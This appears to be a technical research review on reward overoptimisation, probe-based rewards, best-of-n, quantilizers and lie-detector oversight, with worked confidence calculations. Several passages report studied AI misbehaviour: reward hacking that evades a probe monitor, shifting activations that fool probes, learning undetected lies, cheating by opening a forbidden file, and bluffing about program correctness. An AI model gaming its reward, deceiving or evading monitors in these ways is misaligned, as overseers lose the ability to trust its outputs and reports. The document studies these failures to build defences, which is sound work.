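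Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small language models and a gold reward model. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and they used the gold model to choose the better answer in each pair. They trained a new proxy on these choices, then optimized a policy against it for 6,000 steps, measuring the gold score on 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps.

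In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training each proxy on the labels from all rounds so far worked better than using only the newest labels. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores peak at far smaller distances, so a KL budget from one set-up can be badly wrong for another.

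Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, even though the proxy had improved. This was partly because the policy's answers had become less varied, which gave later training a narrower range to learn from. Even with new labels, developers who want to build on each round's policy therefore have to stop each round before the policy is damaged, or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

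### Why a step count gives no likelihood-ratio cap

The likelihood-ratio cap for best-of-n holds because every sample comes from the base distribution, whereas in reinforcement learning only the first batch does. An output that receives a high reward becomes more likely to appear in the next batch and be rewarded again, so its probability can grow exponentially.

Suppose the base policy produces a certain hack once in 10,000 answers, and each update multiplies the hack's odds by 1.1. After 50 updates, the hack appears in 1.2% of answers, about 116 times its original rate. After 97 updates, it appears in half of them. A developer who labelled 200 answers after 50 updates would expect to find two or three hacks, and the average true reward would barely have changed. Stopping after 50 updates limits the hack only if the multiplier is 1.1, because at 1.3 the hack would already appear in 98% of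 answers.

That multiplier depends on the learning rate, the rewards of the other answers in the batch, and how strongly training on one prompt affects the rest, so the step count alone does not determine it. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, code that listed the expected outputs was at first much rarer than other incorrect code that passed the visible tests, but it eventually became dominant.

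Limits on individual updates don't solve the problem. PPO discourages any one update from changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion, typically 20%. Even if every token stayed within that limit, a single update could make a 100-token answer 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, times as likely.

Developers can check whether a particular answer stays within the cap by comparing the probabilities that the original and trained models assign to it. They can do this for a list of known dangerous answers or for every answer in a sample, but not for every possible answer. Answers that have become dangerously more likely may still be too rare to appear in the sample.

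## Experiments that use a probe score as the reward

A reward model that reads finished text gives the same text the same score throughout training. A probe may not, because its score depends on the activations of the network that reads the text, and training can change that network. A probe score can therefore improve without any improvement in behaviour in two ways:

- The text changes so that the probe misjudges it. This can happen even if the network reading the text stays fixed, and ordinary reward models have the same problem.
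- Training changes the activations. The probe's score for a piece of text improves, although a fixed copy of the original network would still give that text its old score.

Researchers can separate the two by applying the probe to both networks. Call the score from a copy of the starting model the frozen score, and the score from the model as it is now the live score. Before training, the two are equal. Afterwards,

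change in live score = (frozen score of new text − frozen score of old text) + (live score of new text − frozen score of new text)

Suppose an honesty probe gives a model's answers an average score of 0.4 before training and 0.9 afterwards. If the probe gives the new answers an average of 0.7 when it is run on the starting model's activations, then 0.3 of the rise comes from the text and 0.2 from changed activations. The 0.3 may include real gains in honesty, but measuring them requires trusted labels.

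Computing rewards from a frozen copy removes the second term but requires running an extra model, and the rewards can still be wrong for some text. Limits on the output distribution don't prevent changes in activations, because two networks can give every output the same probability, and so have a KL divergence of zero, while their activations differ.

### Probes on the network being trained

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) measured both effects in experiments where they knew which answers were hacks. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model bypass the tests. A probe on the model's live activations checked for reward hacking, and each answer it flagged lost points. The researchers had fitted the probe to data from other tasks and set its threshold to flag 5%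 of honest answers. They ran each experiment for 400 training steps with ten random seeds.

Most of the penalized runs still ended in reward hacking, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the original. In all of these runs, the model first learned hacks that the probe would have missed even on the original activations. The activations shifted only after hacking was common. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model would therefore not have prevented the initial failure. Examining only the final model would have revealed both effects but not their order.

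The probe's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. With the 90% detector, a hack received 0.8 points on average after penalties, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. A real probe's mistakes, however, follow a pattern, so training can lead the model to the kinds of hack that the probe regularly misses.

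The researchers also fitted a probe to hacks from three earlier training runs that had no monitor. When they repeated those runs with this probe, no hacking took hold and the activations did not shift. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs that presented the problems in a different order. But its scores became unreliable in the new runs, where changed activations lowered them by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as in the runs where the first probe had failed.

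Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more but also tended to shift the activations more, although the correlation with the shift was weak. With the strongest penalty, 40% of runs broke down and the model gave only wrong answers. The researchers also tried dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them. This prevented any shift in the activations, but some runs still learned hacks that the probe missed.

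Results on two other tasks were mixed. In a medical chat task, the model could gain reward by agreeing with patients' mistaken suggestions. The first probe penalty had no effect. Lowering the threshold, using easier questions and dropping flagged answers together reduced this behaviour by 22.4 percentage points, to the level the model reached when the loophole was absent. In a biography task, where the model could gain reward by inventing facts, the same changes reduced this behaviour by only 9 points. The probe had detected 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

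### "Features as Rewards": correcting hallucinations

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the probe worked against another reward that favoured hacking. Prasad and colleagues instead made the probe score the main reward and computed it from frozen activations. Their model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and the aim was to reduce false statements in long factual answers. The procedure had four steps:

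1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. The model looks at each suspicious claim again and chooses to keep, correct or retract it, then writes a short passage to carry out that choice.
3. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring passages more likely.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, supplied the labels for all four probes. The reward also included the original Gemma model's ratings of legibility and relevance. Before training, only 14.7% of the model's attempted corrections fixed the error, while 69.4% of its retractions were right. The researchers steered the model toward a fixed ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions so that training would not favour retraction, the easier option.

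After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. It used best-of-32 sampling, with the probes choosing among 32 attempts at each correction or retraction. The reduction had three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Inserted corrections made the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
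| The corrections and retractions resolved false claims | 13 |

Much of this improvement did not depend on reinforcement learning. The original model, with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted into the text, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. The monitor caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model fixed 22% of those, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

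Prasad and colleagues looked for signs that the model had found an easier way to raise its score. Without inserted corrections, the trained model averaged 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it had not simply become less informative. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. These checks share a weakness. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any mistake it makes consistently would count as a success in both. The researchers also audited samples by hand.

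#### Best-of-n up to 256

In a separate test, the researchers drew 256 attempts at each correction from the original model. They first took a majority vote among the attempts on whether to correct or retract, then chose the attempt with the highest probe score from those that took the winning option. The success rate was still rising at n = 256. The researchers also had Gemma rate its own attempts from 1 to 10, but the probes did better by nearly 15 percentage points at n = 256.

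Choosing among 256 draws can make an output at most 256 times as likely as it was under the original distribution, which limits the KL divergence to 5.5 nats. The probes remained useful up to that point, but the test can't show where they would have stopped being useful.

#### Activations after training

When the researchers used the reward probes for best-of-32 sampling, the success rates were essentially the same whether the activations came from the original model or the trained one. A deployed system could therefore run without an extra copy of the original model.

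This comparison used one training run, in which the reward came from the frozen copy, so changing the activations could not earn a higher reward. The comparison doesn't show that a probe would stay accurate if its live score were the reward, and Wong and colleagues' results suggest that it might not. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than fooling the probes, but they say further optimization might change this.

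### Writing practice problems for another model

A model trained against a probe can still find text that the probe overrates, even if the probe reads activations from a frozen copy of the model. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write problems that other models could learn from. A problem counted as useful if a second model, the solver, solved it in one, two or three of eight attempts. Checking this during training would have required many solver runs, so they trained a probe to predict usefulness from the activations of a frozen copy of the problem-writing model. After training, they ran the solver on new problems to measure the true reward.

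The table shows the results for programming puzzles with a 3-billion-parameter solver.

| Reward used in training | Useful problems | Share in the most common topic |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.1% | 32% |
| One probe | 20.0% | 74% |
| The lower of two probes' scores | 17.3% | 69% |
| The lower of the first probe's score and that of a probe trained on its mistakes | 15.3% | 32% |

Training on the single probe's score doubled the true reward, although the probe classified only about 65% of problems correctly on balanced data, where guessing would give 50%. It also beat training on the solver's actual results, which reached 14.0% and took more than twice as many solver runs. This may be because the probe gives each problem a graded score, whereas the usefulness label is only yes or no. In these experiments, improvement depended more on how much a probe's scores varied across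 the model's own outputs than on the probe's accuracy.

The puzzles written for the single probe were less varied, with nearly three-quarters of them about sorting or ordering. The average usefulness score doesn't measure this loss, but it matters to anyone who wants a broad set of practice problems. The probe trained on the first probe's mistakes restored the original variety and kept about half of the gain, though this result comes from a single run.

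When the researchers used that second probe alone as the reward, only 1.8% of the problems were useful, down from 10.1% before training, and the solver answered 88.6% of all the problems correctly on every attempt. Optimizing the probe score reduced the true reward even though the activations were frozen.

In a larger experiment, a 27-billion-parameter model inserted bugs into real software. On software that it hadn't seen in training, the share of useful bugs rose from 9.8% (6 of 61) to 19.6% (29 of 148). The share that were too easy fell from 72% to 20%, but the share that the solver could never fix rose from 18% to 61%. Training on the probe score had mostly taught the model to write harder bugs, and many were too hard to be useful. The evidence for the doubling is also thin because the samples are small.

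Wolf and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. Weaker penalties gave more useful problems but less variety. At the weakest setting for mathematics problems, the training run collapsed completely.

### Probes as judges of written answers

The probe can also use activations from a model other than the one being trained. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the true reward was a score on a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer to a given question. A small frozen language model took the question, the answer and one criterion as input, and a linear probe on its final activations estimated the probability that the answer met the criterion. The weighted average of these probabilities over all criteria served as the reward.

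The researchers fitted this probe to 500 answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o had graded, which cost about $2.43. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on science questions. After 800 steps, GPT-4o graded its answers to 100 questions held back from training. The next table shows these grades alongside each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers. The agreement measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria.

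| Judge used for the reward | Agreement on fixed answers | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6-billion-parameter model, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7-billion-parameter model, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4-billion-parameter model, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

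The probe on the largest judge agreed best with GPT-4o on fixed answers, but training against it produced the worst model. Raychev and colleagues found a similar mismatch for judges that write out their reasoning. In a sample of 32 answers from the end of training, the 8-billion-parameter probe's average reward was 1.000, with almost no variation between answers to the same question, while GPT-4o's score for that model was 0.506. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm, compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt, so it learns little when those rewards are nearly identical.

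The 1.7-billion-parameter probe also overstated quality, with an average reward of 0.911 compared with a GPT-4o score of 0.643, but its rewards still varied enough to be useful. Its advantage over written verdicts from the larger judge is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap and each judge had only one training run. Judging took 2.3 hours with the probe and 25 hours with the larger judge.

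A member of the research team also compared 100 pairs of answers blind, and preferred the model trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe in 72 cases and the original in 6. The other 22 were ties or unclear. This confirms that training helped overall, but an earlier checkpoint might have been better still.

### Lie detectors that influence preference labels

Two studies used a probe less directly, to decide which training labels to check more closely. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a set of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They fitted a lie detector to the original model's activations using 5% of the data. For the rest, they simulated a cheap labeller who is fooled by lies and an expensive one who checks any answer the detector flags.

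The researchers deliberately rewarded lies that escaped detection, to test whether a policy would learn to tell them. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. A simulated labeller chose between two answers with probabilities proportional to e^points. It therefore chose an undetected lie over the truth with probability e²/(e² + e), or 73%, and a detected lie over the truth with probability 12%. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it with reinforcement learning.

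#### Detector accuracy

The result depended strongly on the detector's sensitivity, the share of lies it catches. After reinforcement learning with a detector of 95% sensitivity, about 8% of the policy's answers were lies. When sensitivity was below roughly 70–75%, more than 85% of answers were lies.

At 70% sensitivity, the labeller preferred the lie in only about 30% of pairs (0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 73%), so it still favoured honesty on average. The policy became deceptive because reinforcement learning could concentrate on the lies that the detector missed. Direct preference optimization, which did not try out new answers, kept the share of lies below 25% at realistic sensitivities.

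#### KL regularization

The KL penalty kept the policy close to a reference model that had been trained on the preferred answers. When the probe's sensitivity was about 68%, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while weak penalties led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. When sensitivity was about 91%, the penalty's strength mattered much less. The penalty's strength made no significant difference to direct preference optimization. A KL limit could work here because the reference model was fairly honest, and it would offer less protection if the reference model were deceptive.

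#### Model size

Cundy and Gleave found no clear effect of size among models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 405 billion parameters. The same penalty strength leads to different KL divergences in different models, so they adjusted the penalty during training to keep the divergence near 0.15.

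With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest, which was the best result. The trend was clear when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. Below that, it was weaker in Llama models, and at 70% or below it was not statistically significant in Qwen models. Larger models started from a more honest reference model, but when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, their reward models also favoured undetected lies more strongly. The improvement with size therefore depends on an accurate detector and an honest reference model.

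High sensitivity was also hard to maintain on unfamiliar data. When the researchers fitted detectors for Qwen models to a different dataset and set their sensitivity to 90%, the detectors flagged more than 30% of truthful answers in the preference data. A detector trained on text from other models and applied to an 8-billion-parameter model's own answers flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high sensitivities. Each false alarm sends a truthful answer to the expensive labeller. A cheaper version of the method, which simply marks down every flagged answer, did about as well at high sensitivities.

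In both studies, every comparison was between one true answer and one lie, whereas real preference data contains many pairs in which both answers are honest. The detector also never scored the policy's answers during reinforcement learning, so these results don't show what would happen if its output were the reward.

### No full curve of true reward against optimization

None of these studies follows the true reward from the starting policy to a peak and down the other side as optimization of a probe score increases. For ordinary reward models, the gold-model experiments provide such curves. The probe experiments cover only parts of them:

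| Study | Amount of optimization tested | What the true-reward measurements cover |
|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Best-of-n to n = 256; 360 training steps | Success still rising at n = 256; most of the gain from training came by step 300 |
| Wolf and colleagues | Several KL penalty strengths | Final models only |
| Xie and colleagues | 800 training steps | Step 800 only |
| Wong and colleagues | 400 training steps | Hacking throughout training, with the probe as a penalty on another reward |
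| Cundy and Gleave | Several KL penalty strengths | Final models, with the probe used only for labelling |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | One KL divergence | Final models, with the probe used only for labelling |

The peak's location is therefore unknown for every probe in these studies. In Prasad and colleagues' work, success might have kept rising well beyond n = 256 or started to fall soon after. The 8-billion-parameter judge may have declined slowly from a good checkpoint to its final score of 0.506, or its training may have stalled at that level. The best stopping point would depend on which of these happened.

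The shape of the decline is also unknown. If it is gradual, a slightly excessive budget would do little harm, but the collapse in Wolf and colleagues' mathematics run suggests that it can be abrupt. No study compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning on the same probe over a wide enough range to show whether the true reward peaks at a similar KL divergence, or measures how the peak moves as developers add labels or use a larger probe. Gao and colleagues' formulas might also describe probe scores, but nobody has fitted them to probe data.

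## Applying the three limits to a probe score

No study has found the point at which optimizing a probe score starts to lower the true reward, so developers have to look for it with their own probe and labels. Suppose they have an assistant that sometimes misleads its users, an honesty probe that reads a frozen copy of the model, and enough money for a few thousand careful human labels. The true reward is 1 if reviewers judge an answer honest and 0 if they judge it dishonest.

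The reviewers first need a rule for telling lies from mistakes. *Misalignment classifiers*, an essay on evaluating detectors of bad behaviour, notes that the text alone isn't enough to tell them apart, because the same wrong answer could come from deception or error. One workable rule is to use only questions that the model answers correctly when nothing is at stake, and to count a false answer to the same question under pressure as dishonest.

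Reviewers also miss some lies. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something different if the check catches 60% of failures than if it catches 99%. If reviewers never flag an honest answer as a lie, the true failure rate is 5% in the first case and about 3% in the second. Developers can estimate the catch rate by slipping known lies into the review queue.

### Choosing n from labels near the top

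Best-of-n mostly returns answers from the top of the probe's ranking, so that is where most of the labels should go. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 base answers to each of 300 prompts, and rank each prompt's answers by probe score.
2. Divide the rankings into bands that get narrower toward the top.
3. Choose answers at random from each band, at most one per prompt, and have reviewers label them without seeing the scores.
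4. Calculate a lower confidence limit on the share of honest answers in each band, and combine the bands for each n.

Here is one possible result from 700 labels:

| Band of the ranking | Labels | Dishonest | Share honest | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 90th percentile | 100 | 20 | 80% | 69.3% |
| 90th to 99th | 200 | 20 | 90% | 84.2% |
| 99th to 99.9th | 300 | 12 | 96% | 92.7% |
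| Top 0.1% | 100 | 3 | 97% | 90.6% |

Each limit has 98.75% confidence, so all four hold together with at least 95% confidence. The share of best-of-n winners that come from between percentiles a and b is bⁿ − aⁿ. Weighting the bands by these shares gives the whole curve:

| n | Winners from the top 0.1% | Estimated honesty | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 81.1% | 70.9% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 89.1% | 82.7% |
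| 64 | 6.2% | 92.9% | 88.1% |
| 256 | 22.6% | 95.8% | 91.6% |
| 512 | 40.1% | 96.4% | 91.8% |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | 96.6% | 91.4% |

The estimate is still rising at n = 1,024, but the lower limit stops rising near n = 400. Beyond that, more and more winners come from the top band, which has only 100 labels. Choosing n = 256 stays below that point and leaves the lower limit only about 0.3 percentage points under its maximum.

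More labels would justify a larger n. If reviewers labelled another 200 answers from the top band and found six dishonest, the band's estimate would stay at 97% but its lower limit would rise to 94.0%. The combined limit would then reach 93.5% at n = 1,024 and still be rising.

The band limits don't depend on n, so they cover every point on the curve at once. Picking the best point therefore doesn't create the overestimate that comes from picking the best of several noisy checkpoints. However, the calculation assumes that honesty is constant within each band. That assumption fails if the probe's worst errors are at the very top of a band, and the failure matters more as n grows. Developers can use narrower bands, or avoid bands by labelling every likely winner and using the ranked-batch estimator.

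### Checking 300 winners for serious failures

An average of 95.8% could include a few very damaging lies. Before deployment, developers should run best-of-256 on 300 new prompts and have reviewers check each winner for serious deception. If they find none, the highest failure rate f that is consistent with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − f)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

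A system that failed more than 1% of the time would pass this check less than 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if m labels include no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/m, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels. One failure in 300 labels raises the limit from 1% to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. If reviewers catch only 60% of serious lies, the limit after 300 labels with no failures is 1.7%, and developers would need about 500 such labels to lower it to 1%.

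These labels should come from actual winners at the chosen n. Suppose that reviewers instead label 300 answers from the top 1% of the rankings and find no failures. This supports an upper limit of 1% failures in that band, or one in 10,000 of all base answers. Establishing the same limit with random base answers would take about 30,000 labels. But if those failures are the highest-scoring answers, best-of-256 returns one 2.5% of the time and best-of-1,000 9.5% of the time. Finding no failures in the sample therefore doesn't justify an n that selects only from the very top of the band.

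### Setting q for a quantilizer

The 700 labels can also guide a quantilizer. With q = 0.01, nine-tenths of its answers come from the band between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, and the rest come from the top 0.1%. An estimated 96.1% of its answers are honest, with a lower limit of 92.5%. Both figures are slightly higher than for best-of-256, even though the quantilizer makes no answer more than 100 times as likely, while best-of-256 can make an answer up to 256 times as likely. The quantilizer does better here because it never returns an answer from below the 99th percentile, while best-of-256 does so 7.6% of the time.

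#### Gillen's proposal

This approach requires labels for high-scoring outputs. Developers can't always get them, for example when an output is a plan that would be unsafe to try. Taylor's cost bound doesn't require such labels, but setting q from it means knowing the base policy's hidden cost and deciding how much cost is too much. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, proposed calculating q from the proxy's measured error:

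1. Replace the single proxy score with a probability distribution over the possible true rewards of each option.
2. Use labels that played no part in fitting this distribution to put an upper limit on its average error across base options. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability density at the true reward, so it is large when the truth is surprising.
3. Extend the limit to the new policy. If no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the average error grows by at most a factor of 1/q, after adding a constant that makes every error non-negative.
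4. Find the policy with the highest average true reward in the worst case that this limit allows.

The last step determines q. A more accurate proxy allows a smaller q, so the amount of optimization depends on evidence about the proxy. The best policy is often a quantilizer, but sometimes the best policy leaves out the highest-scoring options because their estimated rewards are too uncertain.

In Taylor's simpler version, developers know only that the proxy differs from the true reward by at most k on average, and the best policy is a quantilizer. Suppose that reviewers rate honesty on a scale from 0 to 1 and that probe scores are spread evenly over the same range. The guaranteed true reward is then

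1 − q/2 − k/q

which is highest at q = √(2k), where it equals 1 − √(2k). Halving q therefore requires a proxy with a quarter of the error. If the average error in the sample is 0.02, a standard concentration inequality adds √(ln 20 / 2m) for m labels to give an upper limit on k with 95% confidence:

| Random base answers labelled | Upper limit on k | Best q | Guaranteed average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
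| 300 | 0.091 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

These values of q are far more cautious than the 0.01 in the labelled example, because the calculation assumes that all the error falls among the answers the quantilizer selects. Error bounds derived from learning theory, without a separate validation set, can be even looser. Gillen cites a bound of about 16% for a handwritten-digit classifier whose estimated error is 1.8%.

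#### Objections to the proposal

One commenter argued that almost any way of restraining a policy, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem. Optimality is therefore weak evidence for a method unless the assumed errors resemble real ones. Gillen replied that designers want to solve the problem he had chosen, avoiding selection for overestimates, and that its limit comes from a measurable quantity. That is a good reason to prefer his limit to a guessed q, but it doesn't show that the worst case is realistic.

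Another commenter said the method reduces the damage from optimizing a proxy but does not remove it. Gillen agreed that a policy would still favour overestimated options a little. A third commenter raised the problem of repeated decisions. Gillen's method chooses a distribution over whole plans and then samples each step given the earlier ones, which would preserve the limit. The commenter doubted that real plans can often be split up exactly this way.

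The *AISC team report*, written by Gillen's 2023 team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that an agent that knows how the proxy errs can correct the score and choose the best option. But if the agent's beliefs about the errors are wrong, maximizing the corrected score exploits the mistakes in the correction. The same concern applies to Gillen's upper limit on the error if the labels it is based on come from different prompts than those the system will face.

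### What to track during reinforcement learning

Besides new labels at each checkpoint, developers need cheaper measurements that help them decide when to collect more.

Developers can time these checks by KL divergence from the starting model. Checking after every additional nat limits how far the model moves between checks more reliably than checking after a fixed number of steps, because some steps change the model more than others. At each check, developers can score the new answers with the original probe on the frozen model, test that probe on the current model's activations, and fit a new probe to those activations using fresh labels.

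| Pattern | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen score rises but labelled honesty doesn't | The model has found answers that the probe misjudges | Stop, label those answers and improve the probe |
| The original probe fails on current activations but a new one works | The activations have changed but still carry the concept | Continue only if rewards come from the frozen model |
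| Both probes fail on current activations | Honesty has become harder to read | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Answers get longer as the score rises | The probe may be responding to length | Compare answers of equal length |

Wong and colleagues saw the last pattern in early experiments. Probes that averaged activations over the answer, or used only the last token, were highly sensitive to length, and the model easily evaded them as its answers grew. The researchers switched to a probe that picks out the most suspicious parts of an answer.

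How the reward is computed affects how quickly a probe loses accuracy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained a model on a number puzzle in which it could cheat by opening a forbidden file. When training updates could flow through the probe and directly adjust the model's activations to improve the score, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 98% to 57% by update 150 (guessing would give 50%). When the probe score served only as a reward, or came from a frozen copy, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%.

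A score that training optimizes can't also prove that the training worked. *Drop the Act* (2026) used a frozen probe to discourage written reasoning that is only for show. Its "performativity ratio" is the share of reasoning that the same probe flags. Without independent labels, a fall in this ratio doesn't show that the reasoning has become more genuine.

#### When to stop

Training should end when the KL budget runs out, when the frozen score rises at two consecutive checks without a rise in labelled honesty, or when a newly fitted probe loses accuracy. A clear fall in labelled honesty is also a reason to stop, but honesty sometimes recovers.

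*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied models that judged whether a program was correct or buggy. The reward was b for answering "correct", which was not checked, and r for answering "buggy" with a valid counterexample. A model that bluffed by calling a buggy program correct therefore always earned b. If p is the model's initial rate of valid counterexamples, a simple comparison predicts that honesty survives when p·r is greater than b. In code runs just above this threshold, honesty fell nearly to zero before recovering. On a logic task where p·r was only 95% of b, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%.

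A rule that stopped after two falls would have ended some of these runs near their lowest point. Stopping there would do little harm if developers kept the best earlier checkpoint. They could also continue the run as an experiment, without deploying the model, to see whether honesty recovers. The rewards in this study came from a checker with a simple structure, so a dip during training on a probe score may have a different cause and never reverse.

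When r was three times the break-even value, the models labeled about half of the correct programs as buggy. An honesty reward could similarly teach an assistant to deny having information that it has, so the held-out prompts should include some where a confident answer is the honest one. In logic runs where honesty collapsed, a probe fitted before training could still recover the truth from the model's activations. A working probe therefore shows that the model represents the truth, but not that its answers are honest.

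At 90% honesty, an estimate from 300 labels has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, and using 300 labels at each of 20 checkpoints would require 6,000 in total. If the labels at different checkpoints are independent, each checkpoint needs about 1,800 labels for a two-point decline to equal two standard errors. Reusing the same prompts across checkpoints reduces this number.

A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee safety. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen retracts an earlier view that a little fine-tuning would leave a language model about as safe as before. Gillen argues that any system capable of superhuman research must choose actions for their consequences, however much reinforcement learning went into training it. Some commenters replied that a system can have this ability without pursuing one goal everywhere. The disagreement concerns much more capable systems than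 the assistant in this example, but it shows why the base model needs its own safety checks.

### Comparing the three limits

| | Best-of-256 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Early-stopped reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that any answer's probability can rise | 256 times | 100 times | No fixed limit |
| Estimated honesty (lower limit) | 95.8% (91.6%) | 96.1% (92.5%) | Unknown until after training |
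| Labels | 700, plus 300 to confirm | 700, plus 300 to confirm | 300 per checkpoint, plus 300 to confirm |
| Answers generated per request | 256 | About 100 on average | 1 |
| Possible gain | Limited to answers the base model already produces | Limited in the same way | Can make very rare good answers common |

The quantilizer needs 100 draws on average if developers already know the score that marks the top 1% for each prompt. If they have to estimate that score from a batch, they need several hundred draws. Best-of-n is simpler because it only requires finding the highest score.

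Selection is the better starting point when developers have few labels and a moderate number of requests, because its risks are easier to calculate and developers can switch it off. Reinforcement learning becomes more attractive when the system has to answer millions of requests, or when the base model almost never answers some kinds of prompt honestly. Even 256 attempts at such a prompt may not include one good answer.

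### Whether limiting optimization costs too much

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give Google DeepMind's reasons for doubting that quantilizers are worth using. They argue that limiting optimization restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, and they expect the loss of performance to be too large for the safety gained. They note that most methods of this kind have not been tested in frontier systems. The exception they name is training an agent on short-term results, with an overseer approving its plans.

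The objection is strongest for an agent whose ability comes entirely from searching for good plans. If the best plan is one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will rarely find it. The honesty example is different because the base model already has its skills, and the limit applies only to additional selection for honesty. Moving from q = 0.01 to the top 0.1% would raise estimated honesty only from 96.1% to 97%. Shah and colleagues don't measure how much performance quantilizers lose, and the loss probably varies a great deal between tasks. A more certain drawback is the compute needed to generate 100 or more answers per request. Distillation would avoid most of that compute, but it would also remove the likelihood-ratio cap.

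### Pressure to raise the budget

A commenter on Gillen's proposal worried that developers would always be tempted to allow a little more optimization. Each increase seems harmless, and developers may realize they have gone too far only after it has caused harm. In the worked example, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises estimated honesty by 0.6 points. Four doublings, none of which would look reckless by itself, would raise the cap from 256 to 4,096.

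Repeated testing makes it more likely that a faulty system will pass. A system with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing a check of 300 winners. If developers try ten such systems, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, they would need about 530 clean labels for each attempt.

Gillen thought people would be somewhat less tempted to change a q derived from the proxy's measured error than one picked by hand, but acknowledged that they would still want to bypass the limit. Developers could reinforce the limit by agreeing in advance to raise the budget only after new labels improve the lower confidence limit, and by giving the decision to people who aren't responsible for the system's performance. Neither measure would stop a company determined to override its own rule.

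### When there is no ground truth

Reviewers can judge honesty by a fairly definite standard, comparing what a model says with evidence of what it knows. They have no equivalent standard for a probe for "human values". Careful people disagree about many moral questions, and one participant in the discussion of Gillen's proposal doubted that there is a moral truth for the proxy to approximate. But the calculation of q assumes a true reward from which to measure the error.

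Developers can define the true reward as the judgment of a particular panel after discussion. The guarantee then applies only to that panel's judgment. Suppose the probe's average error is 0.02 relative to one panel, and a second panel's ratings differ from the first's by 0.1 on average. The error relative to the second panel could be as high as 0.12. At that error, the best q rises from 0.20 to 0.49, and the guaranteed rating falls from 0.80 to 0.51. More labels from the first panel would not reduce the disagreement between the panels. For contested values, a narrower target such as "does not threaten the user" allows more optimization, because different panels are more likely to agree on it.

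### Training on the measure or keeping it for checks

If an honesty probe is accurate, developers also have to decide whether to train on it. Matt MacDermott (2025) explains the case for not doing so in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. Suppose 10% of ideas for training an AI system produce an aligned one, meaning one that has the goals its designers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned system is enough to make it pass.

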